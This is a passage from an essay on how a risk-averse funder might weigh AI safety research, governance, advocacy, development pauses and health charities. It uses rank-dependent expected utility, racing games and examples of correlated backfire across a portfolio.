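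The evidence that such research avoids capability gains is indirect, because we can't tell from a benchmark's low correlation with general capability what a particular method will do or how developers will use it.

Avoiding capability gains may also make a project less likely to succeed, because developers have less reason to adopt a method that brings them no commercial benefit. Suppose a safer version of the research project removes its capability gains, and this cuts the chance of backfire from 20% to 10%. If the chance of success stayed at 60%, the expected reduction would rise from 0.6 points to 0.9. A funder could therefore accept a chance of success as low as 45% before the safer version's expected reduction fell below the original's.

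But a funder who applies REU to catastrophes averted and caused would still prefer to do nothing if that chance were halved. Even with a 60% chance of success, the safer version would have a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe and an REU of about −0.006.

### Can governance and advocacy backfire?

Governance work tries to change the rules developers follow, and advocacy tries to persuade the public and governments to adopt those rules. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that both should receive more money because, without enforcement, only cautious companies will adopt expensive safety methods. It ranks three situations from worst to best: strong safety research with weak policy, weak research with weak policy, and strong research with strong policy.

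The missing combination is strong policy with weak research, which might result if a funder moved money from research to advocacy. Regulators can require companies to pass good safety tests only if somebody has developed them. The essay favors expanding advocacy without cutting research budgets, and recommends moving money only if necessary.

Governance work could also raise the risk. A rule that binds only the most careful companies, or only one country, could help less careful rivals catch up. A weak rule could make the public and politicians think the problem is under control. These dangers resemble those of uneven adoption and false reassurance in technical research.

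Advocacy is also risky because people who learn how powerful AI may become could decide to build it faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that many supporters of a race expect the first country with AGI to gain enough power to dominate all others. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A campaign that convinced officials of AI's power but not of its dangers could strengthen the argument for racing. However, the recommendation doesn't show that safety advocates have had this effect, since AI companies also have reasons to advertise what their products may do.

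The evidence for the benefits is also mostly theoretical. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a shared limit on research speed reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety spending did. But the model assumes that the limit exists and that companies obey it, while a grant buys only a chance of establishing one. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of securing a rule that would lower the risk by 5 points. The expected reduction is 0.5 points, slightly less than the research project's 0.6. A funder who dislikes achieving nothing may still reject the campaign because it has a 90% chance of failing.

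We also don't know how quickly the value of further spending on governance falls. Davis and Wildeford (2023) say in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* that the comparison between AI governance and global health needs more work for this reason.

### Would slowing down be safer?

Slower AI development would give safety researchers more time and governments longer to prepare. Company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the White House Accord followed. Neither limits the speed of development, so any slowdown still depends on companies choosing to slow down.

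A voluntary pause could backfire if only cautious companies joined it. In an earlier example, a cautious and a reckless developer were equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The risk of catastrophe was 5% if the cautious one was first and 15% if the reckless one was, so the overall risk was 10%. Suppose the cautious developer pauses to do more safety work and lowers its risk from 5% to 4%. The overall risk would still rise if the pause reduced that developer's chance of being first from 50% to less than about 45%. If both developers paused and each lowered its risk by 1 percentage point, the overall risk would fall to 9%.

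Even a short pause could matter more if AI systems start to do much of the research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Some critics also argue that a pause could end in a burst of progress, since chips and new ideas would keep accumulating during it. The danger would then rise faster than it would have without the pause. The size of the burst would depend on what the pause covered, and it would be smaller if computing power were also limited.

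Another objection is that alignment research needs the most advanced systems, so a pause would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two reasons for believing this. Researchers may be unable to tell whether results from weak systems will apply to much stronger ones, and advanced systems could do some of the alignment research.

In the earlier model of safety learning, if the 10% risk is what remains after ten years of research at a constant rate, an extra year reduces it to 7.9%. If half of the learning depends on new frontier systems and stops during the pause, the risk falls only to 8.9%. If all of it does, the pause does not reduce the risk. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if the objection is largely correct, as long as researchers can still learn something from the systems they have.

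There is also some reason to doubt that developers would use more advanced systems mainly for safety. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured. It closed the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it never kept the promise. If other companies did the same, faster progress would produce better systems without giving researchers the resources to study them.

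A slowdown could also reduce dangers that alignment research doesn't address. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several, including a war to stop a rival from building AGI, the misuse of an obedient AGI to seize power, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. The arguments for these dangers rest on different assumptions, so a person who rejects one may still accept another. A slowdown would give governments and the public more time to adapt, which could help with all of these dangers. But it would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI, such as cures for diseases.

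They describe the case for racing as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because a race is also dangerous for the country that wins it. Suppose the extra danger cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country that expected its rival to hold back would then hold back too, but it would still race if it was sure its rival would race. The success of a proposal to slow down could therefore depend on whether each side trusts the other to keep to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation, and perhaps careful deterrence, could create enough trust, but nobody has tested this with AGI.

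### Are health charities a safer choice?

The Against Malaria Foundation had a positive score under every rule in Duffy's table because its direct effects are well known. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the foundation prevents one death for every $2,676 to $7,458 it spends. Buchak notes that such estimates rely partly on best guesses and leave out some indirect effects. A bed-net programme could therefore do harm, for example through long-run effects on population and resources, but no researcher has shown that it does more harm than good.

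However, preferring steady results differs from being averse to bad outcomes. Buchak compares three kinds of project: a "steady increase" programme, which adds a little value in ordinary circumstances; "existential insurance", which makes a terrible event less likely; and an "existential lottery", which makes an extremely good event more likely. She assigns the terrible event a utility of −100, ordinary circumstances 0 and the extremely good event 100, and supposes that each project adds 1 unit of expected utility.

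If the terrible event and the good event each have a 10% chance and probabilities are squared, the insurance adds 1.81 units of REU, the steady health programme 1.00 and the lottery 0.21. A funder who gives extra weight to the worst states should therefore prefer the insurance to the health programme when their expected values are equal. The insurance could be research that sometimes backfires, as long as it lowered the total chance of the terrible event by the same amount.

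Ambiguity aversion can reverse this ranking. Suppose the insurance might reduce the chance of the terrible event by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points. A funder who considers only the least favourable estimate would value it at nothing and choose the health programme. For a funder averse to both risk and ambiguity, the choice depends on which aversion is stronger.

An AI catastrophe could also cut short the benefits of health charities by killing the people whom bed nets have saved. The 2026 model from Rethink Priorities therefore discounts the scores of other causes by the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe. With the 10% risk in the running example, a health grant worth 10 units would count as 9.

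Doing nothing looks safe only under a difference-making rule, which compares each option with doing nothing. Duffy points out that ignoring existential risks is also risky for anyone averse to the worst outcomes.

### When does it help to divide the money?

A funder can support more than one kind of project. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* uses two charities to illustrate ambiguity, and the same example shows when a risk-averse donor should divide $200. Each charity produces 1 or 2 units of good per $100. If each has an even chance of producing 2, every way of dividing the money produces 3 units on average. The next table shows how a donor who squares probabilities would value the options.

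| Use of the $200 | Possible results | REU |
|---|---|---|
| All to one charity | 2 or 4 | 2.50 |
| Half to each, and they succeed or fail together | 2 or 4 | 2.50 |
| Half to each, with independent results | 2, 3 or 4 | 2.63 |
| Half to each, and exactly one does well | Always 3 | 3.00 |

The donor gains most from dividing the money if one charity does well exactly when the other does badly, and gains nothing if the two always succeed or fail together. Because a split can be strictly better than giving everything to one charity, the donor may choose it even if one charity is slightly worse on average.

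AI projects could also offset each other in this way. Safety methods that are cheap enough for reckless companies to adopt are most useful if governments fail to regulate. Work on an international agreement helps only if governments cooperate, in which case the cheap methods may add less. A funder who supports both is less likely to achieve nothing than a funder who supports only one.

Buchak points out that a risk-averse donor may give everything to one charity instead of dividing the money. This can happen when the charity protects against a danger that already exists, because its benefits arrive when the world is otherwise worst off.

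A funder who cares only about whether humanity survives gains nothing by splitting the money out of caution. Suppose each project's effect is proportional to its funding, and the alternative can backfire as described above. Giving all the money to the research project leaves a 9.4% chance of catastrophe, while splitting it equally between the two leaves 9.55%. Outcome risk aversion can't favour the split, because survival and catastrophe are the only possible outcomes and the split makes survival less likely.

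Even a risk-neutral funder may divide the money, because the best project may run short of good ways to spend more or because one project may make another more effective. Buchak cites an example from James Snowden's work on charitable giving, in which one charity diagnoses a disease and another cures it. Safety tests and laws that require companies to use them may complement each other in the same way.

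Another reason, from Davis and Wildeford, is that we don't know which decision rule is right. They think a person would need to be unreasonably confident in one rule, perhaps more than 90%, to ignore the others. They look for projects that do well under several rules and, if there are none, suggest dividing resources in proportion to how reasonable each approach seems. In the last version of the running example, this could mean leaving some of the money unspent, because doing nothing is best under the difference-making rule.

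### Does risk aversion fade over many choices?

A funder who makes many grants can expect some of the good and bad luck to cancel out. Several philosophers have argued that this makes risk aversion nearly irrelevant in practice, because over a lifetime of choices a risk-averse person would choose as a risk-neutral one does.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson tests the argument with a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble's expected value is slightly higher, at 1.01 cures. Wilkinson proves that if the choice is repeated often enough, with independent results, a person who follows REU with a continuous risk function will prefer to gamble every time. The same holds for most concave utility functions.

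But the number of repetitions can be very large. If utility is the square root of the number of cures, the person must face the choice more than 2,540 times before gambling becomes the better policy. If utility is logarithmic, the figure is about 5,060.

For REU with squared probabilities, Wilkinson says gambling becomes better after only 11 choices, but this appears to be a mistake. Eleven gambles have a 10.5% chance of curing anyone, so their REU is only about 1.1, compared with 11 for the certain cures. By the REU formula, gambling becomes better only after roughly 320,000 choices. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion that risk aversion survives in many cases, including decisions with very high stakes, decisions that a person rarely faces, and choices by strongly risk-averse people.

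Grants to prevent an AI catastrophe have high stakes, and their results add up differently from those of cures. A charity that cures a hundred people produces a hundred separate benefits, while a hundred grants against the same catastrophe all affect whether a single event happens. A funder who counts only catastrophes averted or caused therefore can't rely on later successes to make up for having caused one. The argument that successes make up for failures in the long run applies more naturally to a funder who counts changes in risk, since many small changes can add up.

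### What if every project fails for the same reason?

Suppose the funder counts changes in risk and divides the research budget between several smaller projects. Each has the same chances as the original project, and its effects are smaller in proportion to its budget. The expected reduction in risk stays at 0.6 points however many projects there are. The next table shows how the REU with squared probabilities depends on how much of the 20% chance of backfire comes from a cause that would make every project backfire at once.

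| Number of projects | All backfires independent | Half the chance shared | All of it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Very many | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.12 |

If the projects backfire independently, four are enough to beat doing nothing, and with very many the funder's risk aversion hardly matters. If half the chance of backfiring is shared, there is a 10% chance that all the projects backfire together, however many there are. If all of it is shared, the funder should reject the whole portfolio, regardless of how many projects they divide it into.

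Intense competition between developers is one plausible cause of backfire that AI safety projects share. Competition encourages companies to turn safety methods into more capable products and to take more risk when their systems seem safer. It also makes companies less likely to join a pause and gives them a reason to resist or evade regulation. A portfolio of technical research, governance work and support for a slowdown may therefore look diverse but still depend heavily on how intense the competition becomes.

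Estimates of a portfolio's value can easily miss causes of harm that its projects share. The 2023 software tool from Rethink Priorities draws its inputs independently, and its developers warn that the correlations they left out could be decisive. To find shared causes, a funder can ask what would have to happen for each project to do harm, and see how often the same answer comes up. Replacing a project with another of the same kind won't help if the same thing would make both harmful. Funding work that remains useful in a fierce race, such as safety methods that save companies money, may protect the portfolio more than just adding another project.
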